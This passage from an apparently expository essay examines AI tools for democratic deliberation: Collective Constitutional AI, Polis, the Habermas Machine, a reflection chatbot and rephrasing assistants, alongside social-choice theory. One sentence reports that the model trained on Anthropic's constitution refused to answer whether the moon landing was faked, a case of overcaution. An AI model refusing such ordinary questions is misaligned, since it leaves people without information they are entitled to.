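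The researchers conclude that language models can capture these dimensions reliably. They found that public speakers mostly wrote civil, rational, constructive comments that appealed to the common good. Other users were uncivil more often and expressed more negative emotion, but they joked more and engaged more with one another. A score based only on civility and rationality would rank the public speakers highest, even though deliberation requires people to respond to each other.

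It is less certain that such scores can be trusted on another site. In *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, Kroon, Trilling and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 automated measures, including some from generative AI, on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos, and found strong variation between groups of models. Even if a model detected anger perfectly, somebody would still have to decide whether anger should raise a comment's score, lower it or make no difference.

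### What moderators put first

Volunteer moderators apply a definition of good discussion every day, and it differs from the theorists' on equality. Heitmayer (2026), in *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model*, reports on interviews with 32 Reddit moderators, who together oversee 123 communities. Their views on quality generally fitted the ideals of civility and rationality, but not equality, because they gave priority to excluding people who act in "bad faith", meaning those who repeatedly refuse to make amends for breaking the rules.

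Goddard (2024), in *Assessing the quality of online dialogue*, also interviewed Reddit moderators and found that they cared less about a violation than about the intention behind it. They use warnings partly to learn what the user intended, because apologising or rephrasing shows good faith and repeating the insult does not. A model that scores comments one at a time would miss this difference, because two people can post the same words and respond differently to the warning.

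The moderators' priority is understandable, since one persistent troll can drive away many potential participants. But interviews with moderators give only the moderators' side. Someone who keeps breaking a rule may be trying to wreck the discussion or may think the rule is unfair, and the objectors on the vaccine forum would surely put themselves in the second group. Habermas's requirement of open participation protects people who break a rule because they think it is unfair, so a moderator who sets that requirement aside has to be right about the rule-breaker's motives.

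### Adding up people who disagree

A site could ask its users what they value instead of relying on theorists or moderators, but it would then have to combine their answers. Suppose three parents, A, B and C, use a scale from 0 to 10 to rate three statements that the forum might adopt as its guiding rule.

| Statement | A | B | C | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
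| Y | 3 | 7 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

X wins if the rule is to choose the statement with the highest total. This rule reflects the utilitarian view that the group should get as much satisfaction as possible, whoever receives it. Z wins if the rule is to choose the statement with the highest minimum. This reflects an egalitarian view, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that an arrangement should be judged by how it treats the person who does worst under it. Y wins if the statements are compared in pairs by majority vote, because B and C both prefer it to X and to Z. This reflects the majoritarian view that each person should have one equal vote on every comparison, however strongly they feel.

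The parents' answers are the same under every rule, but someone can object to each result. C can object that X's total is high because A is so enthusiastic about it. A can object that the rule that picks Y doesn't account for how much A dislikes it. A and B can object to Z because they both prefer X.

Adding the ratings also treats a point from A as equal to a point from B, but A may just tend to give high numbers. One could rescale the ratings so that each person's lowest becomes 0 and highest becomes 1. The totals are then about 1.33 for X, 2 for Y and 0.95 for Z, and Y wins. Judging by the worst-off person no longer picks a winner, because each statement is somebody's last choice and so gets a 0. The ratings alone don't show whether to rescale them.

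In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid these choices using rankings alone. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. He added two modest-sounding requirements. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. By Arrow's theorem, a rule can meet all these conditions only by making one person a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

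Majority voting has no dictator, but it can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If C raised Z's rating from 5 to 7, majorities would prefer X to Z, Z to Y, and Y to X. A rule that compares options in pairs, such as the one the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, uses to choose among draft statements, then needs a way to break the cycle.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to adding up ratings, because ratings contain more information than a ranking, but adding them requires comparing how strongly different people feel. Rescaling makes that comparison look neutral, but it breaks Arrow's second requirement. Suppose the forum added a fourth statement, which A rated 5 and B and C both rated 0. The range of B's and C's ratings would widen, and X's rescaled total would rise from 1.33 to about 2.21. Y's total would stay at 2, so X would overtake Y without anyone changing their mind about either. The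 theorem means that whoever chooses the rule also chooses which reasonable demand to give up, but it doesn't make every group decision arbitrary.

### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) made these choices in practice when they trained a language model on principles from members of the American public. Their method builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model compares pairs of answers to pick the one that better fits a principle, and training favours the answers it picks. The AI company Anthropic had written such a constitution for its Claude models. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, wanted to know what would change if the public supplied the principles.

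The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults whose mix of age, gender, income and geography matched the adult population, but the survey company could not track race. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the researchers required each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

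The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and ones that training could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. If 90% of a large group and 30% of a small one agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 60% of both groups accept scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although fewer people may support it overall. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the top statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Finally, they merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose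 the response that is most respectful".

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the principles. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test for stereotypes, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. Human ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. The difference in harm ratings was barely significant, but the paper calls that score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness"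 in its table, so it is unclear which model did better.

The models also handled disputed questions differently. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other refused to answer. On political questions, the public model declined to give an opinion more often. This probably explains why its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political views, across the whole spectrum. People can want an AI to be impartial without wanting it to share their opinions, so these less representative answers may be what the public wanted.

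The experiment shows that ordinary people's principles can change a model's behaviour without an obvious loss of ability. It provides weaker evidence that the model obeys those principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of this. In 2025, *C3AI*, a paper on crafting and evaluating constitutions, pointed out that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Impartiality and accuracy can conflict over vaccines, for example, and the participants never voted on which should prevail.

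*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication lets a group block a statement that most of its members reject, but this protects only minorities that show up as a separate group in the voting patterns. If 14% of each group opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and enter the constitution. People with a particular disability, or parents of children who react badly to vaccines, could easily be scattered across the groups in this way.

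### Revising the rules along the way

Perhaps nobody has to settle these questions in advance, because communities can revise their rules as they learn. In Habermas's theory, participants can debate even the procedures of their discussion. A chapter in the handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce describes democracy as a "living experiment" that societies keep testing and redesigning. Heitmayer's account of "norm repair" applies a similar idea to everyday moderation. People will always break rules, so the quality of a dialogue depends partly on how moderators and users respond, for example with warnings and temporary bans.

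This reply is right that a first definition need not be final, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave values unwritten. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written constitution makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than training on the opaque choices of paid raters. Likewise, if the forum assistant's values were written down, parents could point to the sentence they object to, which they couldn't do if it had only learned roughly what moderators delete.

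Revising a rule also depends on earlier decisions. The community needs a way to tell that a rule has failed. If it uses a toxicity score, the forum will look healthier when the angriest parents give up and leave. It also needs a way to count support for a new rule, so it again has to choose between X, Y and Z. Finally, it needs the power to make the change. A Reddit moderator can lift a ban in a minute, but a town forum that rents its assistant from an AI company can't retrain the model.

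The people with the best reason to change a rule may no longer be there to vote on it. The moderator could reasonably start with a short, provisional list of principles, as long as she decides before anything is deleted who can appeal and who can amend the list. She should also ask the parents who have left why they did.

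## Can AI write statements that divided groups accept?

A moderator who wants to know what the parents on the vaccine forum agree about could read all 300 comments and write a summary. She could also use Polis, the voting site from the constitution experiment, which looks for agreement among statements that participants have written. The Habermas Machine, presented by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, instead writes new statements and predicts who will accept them.

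### How Polis finds agreement

Polis has no reply button, so people can vote on one another's statements but can't answer them. The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, so each person's votes form a row of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which these rows differ most, and Polis uses them as the axes of a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

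On the vaccine forum, the groups would probably be supporters and opponents of the rule. Opponents would vote against "every child on a team should have the vaccine", but both groups might accept "the school board should hold a public meeting before it changes a health rule". Polis would rank the second statement higher because it multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, as it did for the public constitution.

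In 2015, volunteers and officials in Taiwan used Polis in a consultation process called vTaiwan to discuss UberX, a service in which drivers without taxi licences carried paying passengers. The voters soon split into one group that favoured Uber and another that opposed it. They kept adding statements over about four weeks, and about 95% of voters agreed with one of these, that the government should use the dispute to push taxi companies towards Uber's quality of service. Officials then went through the results with Uber and the taxi industry in a public meeting.

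In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that passengers could book by app and drivers did not have to paint yellow. Uber took longer to comply. It suspended its service in February 2017, after Taiwan sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed rental-car companies. When a 2019 rule stopped rental cars from operating like taxis, Uber switched to licensed taxi drivers. The consultation probably helped to shape the rules, but the government needed fines to make Uber follow them.

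Polis can find agreement only on statements that somebody has thought of. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that votes on separate statements may miss people's reasoning. They are among the developers of the Habermas Machine, which takes whole paragraphs of opinion as input.

### From five opinions to one statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the machine as a "caucus mediator". A human caucus mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. In the study, group members never talk to one another. An invented group of five can show how the procedure works on one of the study's questions, whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16.

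Each member has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. Ann thinks 16-year-olds who pay tax should have a vote. Bilal thinks people who first vote while at school will keep voting. Carys would trust 16-year-olds with local elections but not national ones. Dan leans towards keeping the voting age at 18 because he thinks pupils would copy their teachers, and he dislikes the idea of two voting ages. Ewa wants to keep it at 18 and above all wants a clear rule.

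A language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The developers had trained it further on group statements that earlier participants rated highly. Four of the candidates might be:

- **Lower:** reduce the age to 16 for all elections and teach every pupil about politics.
- **Trial:** reduce it to 16 for local elections only, then review the results.
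- **Divided:** the group wants better teaching about politics but disagrees about the age.
- **Keep:** leave the age at 18 and improve the teaching.

A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, using what that member wrote. It gives every statement a score for every member. The developers trained it on real rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers statement *i* to statement *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)), where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two scores. If one statement scores 1 point higher than another, the member should prefer it about 73% of the time. Suppose the model predicts these rankings:

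| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lower | Trial | Divided | Keep |
| Bilal | Lower | Trial | Divided | Keep |
| Carys | Trial | Divided | Keep | Lower |
| Dan | Divided | Keep | Lower | Trial |
| Ewa | Keep | Lower | Trial | Divided |

The machine then runs a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Four of the five members prefer Lower to Trial, four prefer Trial to Divided, and four prefer Divided to Keep. But three of the five prefer Keep to Lower, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

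The Schulze method breaks the circle by also counting indirect victories, which are chains of direct ones. A chain's strength is the number of members who support its narrowest victory. The chain from Lower through Trial and Divided to Keep has a strength of 4, because four members support every step. The strongest chain from Keep back to Lower has a strength of 3, so Lower beats Keep. Lower also beats Trial and Divided by 4 to 3 on this measure, so it wins the election. Carys, Dan and Ewa could fairly complain, since all three would rather keep the voting age at 18 than lower it for all elections. The method overrides their majority because it is the narrowest in the circle.

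The developers chose this method partly because it keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. A language model can easily write the same thing twice in slightly different words. If people could vote only for their first choice, Ann might pick one version of Lower and Bilal another, and both versions could lose to a statement with less support.

The simulated election decides only which statements the members see. The machine repeats the process to produce several winners, which the members rate and rank themselves. The Schulze method combines their real rankings, and the members then criticize the top statement, again in private. Dan might write that it ignores the influence of teachers, and Ewa that it hides some members' opposition to any change. The machine uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write a new set of statements. One might say that most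 of the group would lower the age if schools taught politics impartially, while some would keep it at 18 because they doubt that schools can. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The prediction and election stages seem to matter more than the writing. Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that these stages contributed most to the groups' approval when the developers tested the system with parts removed. The specially trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that the developers had only given instructions.

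### What the experiments found

The 2024 study involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online research platform. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statements. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

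The machine's lead was modest, since the figure would have been about 50% if the statements had been equally good. The mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105. Length affected people's judgments, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it.

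Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the article's summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

The critiques improved the statements. In three rounds of experiments with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked the revision only because they had put in extra effort before seeing it, so the researchers ran a check with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that received them. Participants ranked those statements higher, which suggests that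 the machine used the critiques well.

The researchers measured division by asking people before and after the session how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Each group's score was the gap between the percentages of its members on each side, so a higher score meant less division. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, roughly equivalent to one person in every five groups switching to the majority side. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

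To test whether reading other people's views would have the same effect without a mediator, the researchers had 372 people rate each other's written opinions instead of group statements. Division did not change, which supports the idea that mediation helped beyond exposure to other views. But the article's summary overstates the comparison when it says these people "directly exchanged views, unmediated". They read and rated paragraphs but could not question or answer one another, so the study did not compare the AI mediator with ordinary conversation.

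The benefit may not depend on AI either. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. They suggest that the private mediation process may have brought people together, whoever wrote the statement. If so, the machine's main advantage is speed, since it takes seconds and a person takes several minutes.

### What happened to minorities

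A mediator could reduce division by favoring the majority's views. To check for this, the researchers used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, and placed every opinion and group statement on a line between a sentence rejecting the proposal and one accepting it. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. The revised statements gave them a weight of 0.36, probably because people who were disappointed by the first statement used their critiques to move it closer to their own views.

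This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore minorities, but it measures only how far a statement leans for or against a proposal. A final statement that favoured lowering the age to 17 could fall between Ann's and Dan's positions without mentioning Dan's worry about teachers. People in a minority who want their reasons included might then feel no better represented than before.

The members' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups moved further when they saw more statements that leaned towards the majority's view. People may have moved to fit in or because the majority had better arguments, and the results do not show which.

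The prediction stage could also treat people unequally, and a group average would hide this. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write non-standard English. If the model misinterprets Bilal's opinion, it fills in his ballot wrongly in the simulated election. The developers suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, which seems a sensible minimum for any serious use.

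### A representative sample

Volunteers on a research platform differ from the public, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The Sortition Foundation, which helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited the participants, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and the groups again became less divided.

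Because separate groups considered the same questions, the researchers could also see whether their views moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Views on Brexit did not change.

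Political leanings in the language model could have influenced these shifts. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, but with only 200 people, the test could have missed a small bias. The shifts also do not show that people became better informed, because the researchers left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears.

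### From a study to a public forum

In these experiments, the researchers assigned people to groups of up to five, paid them, gave them equal turns, and vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. The vaccine forum, by contrast, has 300 comments, parents who are already furious with one another, and perhaps a few people with more than one account. The study gives no direct evidence about how well the machine would work in such a forum.

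The machine also has no way to check facts. Tessler and colleagues admit that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If four of five parents believed that the measles vaccine causes autism, the machine could succeed at its task by writing a clear and popular statement that said so. The group's beliefs would be no more accurate, and its members might become more confident in the error because everyone had endorsed it.

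A newer language model could read a thousand opinions at once, but in their 2026 paper Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking a large group's approval might produce short, bland statements. It would also be hard to check whether such a statement was based on opinions that nobody had expressed. They propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everybody. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if one person at each table held the same unusual view, all 100 tables might leave it out, and the next stage would not include an opinion that 100 people shared.

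The developers have not tested this plan, or tried the machine on a binding decision. People in the study had little reason to lie, because their answers could not change the voting age. With a real decision at stake, Ewa might claim to find any change intolerable to pull the statement towards her view. Exaggerating is less rewarding when the machine uses rankings than it would be if the machine added up ratings, but people may still be tempted. The 2026 paper acknowledges that some people may learn to manipulate the system with practice, and raises the question of whether people would take part in good faith once the stakes were real.

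### Is agreement the right aim?

Several philosophers object to the goal itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes Volpe's central worry to be that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Someone who endorses a statement because its AI-generated wording is acceptable to them has not necessarily heard a reason to change their mind.

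The developers reply that people can find "common ground" by accepting a statement as a fair account of where the group stands, even if they disagree on the issue. A statement that the group agrees on better teaching but disagrees about the voting age would qualify, and it could give the group an agenda for its next discussion. This reply has some merit, since a clear account of a disagreement is often useful. But the machine selects statements it predicts people will rank highly, and in the invented group, the statement that reports the disagreement loses to one that takes a side. If the aim is to describe disagreement honestly, the designers should ask people whether a statement does that, as well as whether they agree with it.

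Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design assumes a theory of democracy. A language model proposed the questions and the designers removed some of them, so citizens did not control the agenda. Participants only wrote opinions and judged statements in private, and he thinks a process in which people don't exchange arguments is not deliberation. He also thinks the machine has to produce an agreement to count as working, whereas real deliberation can succeed even if the parties still disagree at the end.

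He adds that the machine rests on a misreading of Habermas. The developers named it after him because he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas asked people to be open to agreement but did not expect them to reach it. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Both the result and the procedure that produced it must stay open to challenge.

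Habermas himself rejected the association. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), he told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that someone was apparently using his name for promotion. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project. Even if the machine works, a high approval rate does not show that a group has deliberated in Habermas's sense.

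Parts of Palomo Hernández's case are weaker. He calls the machine's approach to fairness utilitarian, but he relies on a 2022 predecessor that could choose the statement with the highest average predicted approval. The 2024 version uses rankings, partly because its developers doubted that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. He also concedes that the machine could work on questions that participants choose. He says that the machine's final statement is closed to further debate, but the developers describe it as a proposal that people can criticise, revise or reject.

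His objection to private participation is harder to answer. The developers point out that privacy frees people from pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But Tessler and colleagues accepted in 2026 that the format gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. A blog post from the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Losing the conversation may be acceptable when a town needs an agreed text by Friday, but it matters much more for neighbours who will have to run the swimming club together afterwards.

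Zaghouani suggests giving participants more control. Every statement would include a line naming the unresolved conflict. Participants could see which contributions had influenced each phrase, which the software would work out partly by removing a contribution, rewriting the phrase and checking what changed. Each person could challenge three phrases per round, and members of small groups could challenge more. Participants would also have to ratify the final statement and could veto it. This is still a plan, but on the vaccine forum it would at least let the father object if the statement reduced his daughter's bad reaction to "safety concerns".

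### Do people trust the machine too much?

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that people may have approved of the statements because they thought the machine was objective. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, which summarises their published reply to the study, they worry that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the model's training. A participant who thinks a computer has no opinions may not realise that its designers chose its goals. Participants in the main experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements.

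The best evidence that this explanation is incomplete comes from the experiment on critiques. The machine wrote every statement in it, so an air of objectivity should have helped them all equally, yet people preferred those that took their critiques into account. People also converged in rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that they do not need a computer's authority to move closer together.

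Neither result rules out an effect from the machine's apparent neutrality, which could explain part of the difference between people who judged its statements and people who only read each other's opinions. A direct test would give participants the same statement and tell some of them that a person wrote it. The developers worry more about the opposite problem, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it does well. They recommend explaining how the system works, which should help with both problems by giving people better grounds to trust or distrust it.

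### Equal votes and unequal stakes

In a procedure like this, the people most affected by a decision may have no more say than anyone else, or no say at all. Everyone in the study was an adult, so on the voting-age question, the 16-year-olds who stood to gain a vote had no part in deciding what counted as common ground. Even if Ann's group had included a 16-year-old, the Schulze method would have given that teenager's ranking the same weight as Ewa's.

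There is a strong case for giving each person equal weight. Elections do not give extra votes to the people a policy will affect most, partly because everyone would claim to be one of them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that a cheap digital process could include many more of the people a decision affects. They also point out that designers could change the voting rule to give a minority more influence.

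Inviting more people would help the 16-year-olds, but a rule that favours minorities is a poor substitute for one that considers how much people have to lose. The smallest group in a discussion may have little to lose, and those with the most to lose may be too few or too ill to appear in it. The developers name school boards among the more practical places to use the machine. If the board in the vaccine dispute used it, the board would have to make sure it heard from the father and from families whose children cannot have the vaccine, and decide whether their objections could block a statement that everyone else was happy to sign.

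## Can AI help people discuss better with one another?

If the school board used the Habermas Machine, it would get a statement agreed on by parents who had never spoken to one another. Tessler and colleagues leave live discussion to human moderators or other software. Several tools are designed to moderate such discussions, in which people talk to one another directly. On the vaccine forum, these tools could ask parents questions before they post, suggest gentler wording, give everyone a turn, or chart the arguments made so far.

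Researchers judge these tools mainly by transcripts of what people said and surveys of how they felt about the discussion, including whether they think they understand their opponents. Neither shows whether a group would make a better decision with the tool.

### Seven minutes of questions

Koralus wanted AI to question people without trying to win them over. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot of roughly this kind on 1,173 US participants in 391 groups of three. Each person read a short factual introduction to one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, study or do community service, or letting police use live facial recognition in public places.

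The researchers then randomly assigned people to spend seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video. Those in the first two conditions saw the same three prompts:

- What do you think of the policy, and what is your main reason?
- What do you know about it, what don't you know, and what are you assuming?
- How might someone who disagrees argue?

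The chatbot ran on Gemma 4, a Google language model. Its instructions were to reply in two or three sentences and not to argue for either side, praise the user's view or criticise it. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step. It could also raise an opposing consideration, but not one objection after another, since that might make people defensive. In the last two minutes it helped the user sum up. Afterwards, people who had prepared in the same way discussed the policy in groups by text for ten minutes, without AI.

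The researchers scored the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index adapted for online chat. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had written alone, which scored about the same as the video groups.

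The gains were largest in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38 compared with the video and 0.30 compared with solitary writing). The other 88 groups showed no detectable gain, but that result is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the divided groups. Justification, respect for counterarguments and attempts at compromise all rose a little compared with the video groups, but none of these differences was statistically significant on its own, so it is unclear which part of the discussion improved.

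The surveys showed smaller effects. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people who had written alone (*d* = 0.17) or watched the video (*d* = 0.16). They also reported more empathy than those who had written alone, but not significantly more than those who had watched the video. Most differences between the groups had faded by the end of the discussion, perhaps because talking to real opponents had a similar effect.

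The chatbot does not seem to have pushed people towards one side. Before the discussion, about 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of the video watchers. But by the end, people in all three conditions had changed their views by about the same amount and in the same direction.

### Better judgment or better phrasing?

The solitary writers answered the same questions without a detectable gain, so the conversation with the chatbot must have added something. This weakens the objection that the chatbot only taught people to write comments that score well. That objection is based on the overlap between the questions, which ask for a reason and an opposing argument, and the index, which gives points for both.

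The difference may have come from the chatbot's ability to supply an opposing argument, which a blank page can't do, rather than from its questions. For example, it told one opponent of facial recognition that a supporter might see the technology as a necessary trade-off for public safety. No participant spent the seven minutes talking to another person, so the results don't show that the partner had to be an AI.

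Li and colleagues compare that opponent, who had used the chatbot, with another who had written alone. In the group discussion, the first acknowledged that the technology could help find criminals and missing people, but warned that police could then use it for anything. The second asked what would happen if the system misidentified them as a criminal, and said that police in their town were stalking wives and former partners. The first scored 7.40 and the second 3.80. Both ended as strongly opposed as they began. The first comment is more balanced, but a town council deciding whether to buy the cameras might learn more from the second.

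Another of the researchers' examples counts against the objection. A supporter of the Medicaid requirement admitted to the chatbot that they couldn't say how best to implement it. When the chatbot asked how the requirement fitted with their remark that health leads to wealth, they noticed that the problem was circular, because people may need health care before they can work. They later told their group that the rule might unfairly hurt people with health problems, and their support fell by one point on a seven-point scale. Their thinking seems to have changed as well as their phrasing, although the researchers chose this example to illustrate the benefit.

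The scores also don't measure whether people know the limits of their knowledge, which Johnson and colleagues consider central to wisdom. About 42% of the solitary writers admitted that they didn't know something about the policy, compared with 22% of the chatbot's users. The solitary writers also rated their understanding of the policy lower than people in the other conditions did. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which people who tried to explain a policy found that they understood it less well than they had thought. But people who admitted a gap in their knowledge scored slightly lower for justification in the discussion. So solitary writing may have made people more realistic about their knowledge without raising their scores. The chatbot did raise scores, but it didn't reduce people's confidence that they understood the policy.

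The scoring is another weakness, because the same model, Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. People may have picked up a style from Gemma that it then rated highly. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88, but it could share Gemma's biases. Human raters who checked 108 messages agreed reasonably well with Gemma on the total score (0.70), but hardly at all on respect for groups (0.05). The total score is therefore more reliable than some of its components.

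No group had to decide anything, so the experiment cannot show that the chatbot improved decisions. Researchers could come closer to testing this by asking groups a factual question, such as how many people would lose Medicaid under a work requirement, and comparing their answers with what later happened.

Li and colleagues suggest that even a 30-second exchange before someone posts on Reddit or X could interrupt an angry reaction. But they tested a much longer exchange, on paid volunteers, in groups where everyone had prepared in the same way. The angriest parents on the vaccine forum would probably skip the questions, and nobody knows yet whether a few prepared people can improve a discussion for the rest.

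### Suggesting other words

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which AI intervened during the conversation. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans chatted online in pairs, each with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. At every other turn, the software held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

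People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The accepted versions contained more agreement, acknowledgement and positive emotion than the originals, but covered the same topics. The other person in the chat benefited most. When a writer received at least one suggestion, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. The partner's willingness to respect opponents in general was also about 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats that reached the full four suggestions. The writers who received suggestions did not rate the conversation better, but they also reported more respect for opponents.

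Only 44% of participants were in full-length chats, so the 6-point figure comes from people who stayed. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people in equally long chats without the tool. The comparison is fair if the suggestions didn't affect who left early, and the researchers' checks support that assumption.

The objection about phrasing applies more strongly here. The software wrote the words that made the partner feel understood, and it offered them whether or not the writer had been rude. A father who reads "I can see you care a lot about this issue" may conclude that another parent has thought about his daughter, when that parent only clicked a button. The respect that writers reported for their opponents is some evidence that the exercise changed more than the wording. But the researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

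The tool had no more effect on people's views about gun laws than an ordinary chat did. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring, because they wanted to improve conversations without steering opinions. The result also gives no reason to expect better policy decisions. The tool preserves the content of every message, so it cannot supply a fact or argument that both people have missed.

Later researchers tried to fill that gap. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested ArgumentBot, a program that joined ten-minute group chats and asked whether people had considered a particular argument, followed by a short explanation that two of the researchers had written. In two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, it appeared as an ordinary participant or a moderator and was sometimes labelled as an AI. It broadened the range of arguments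 even when people knew it was an AI. This changed the content of the discussions, but a wider range helps a decision only if the added arguments are good and people weigh them.

### A moderator made of queues and timers

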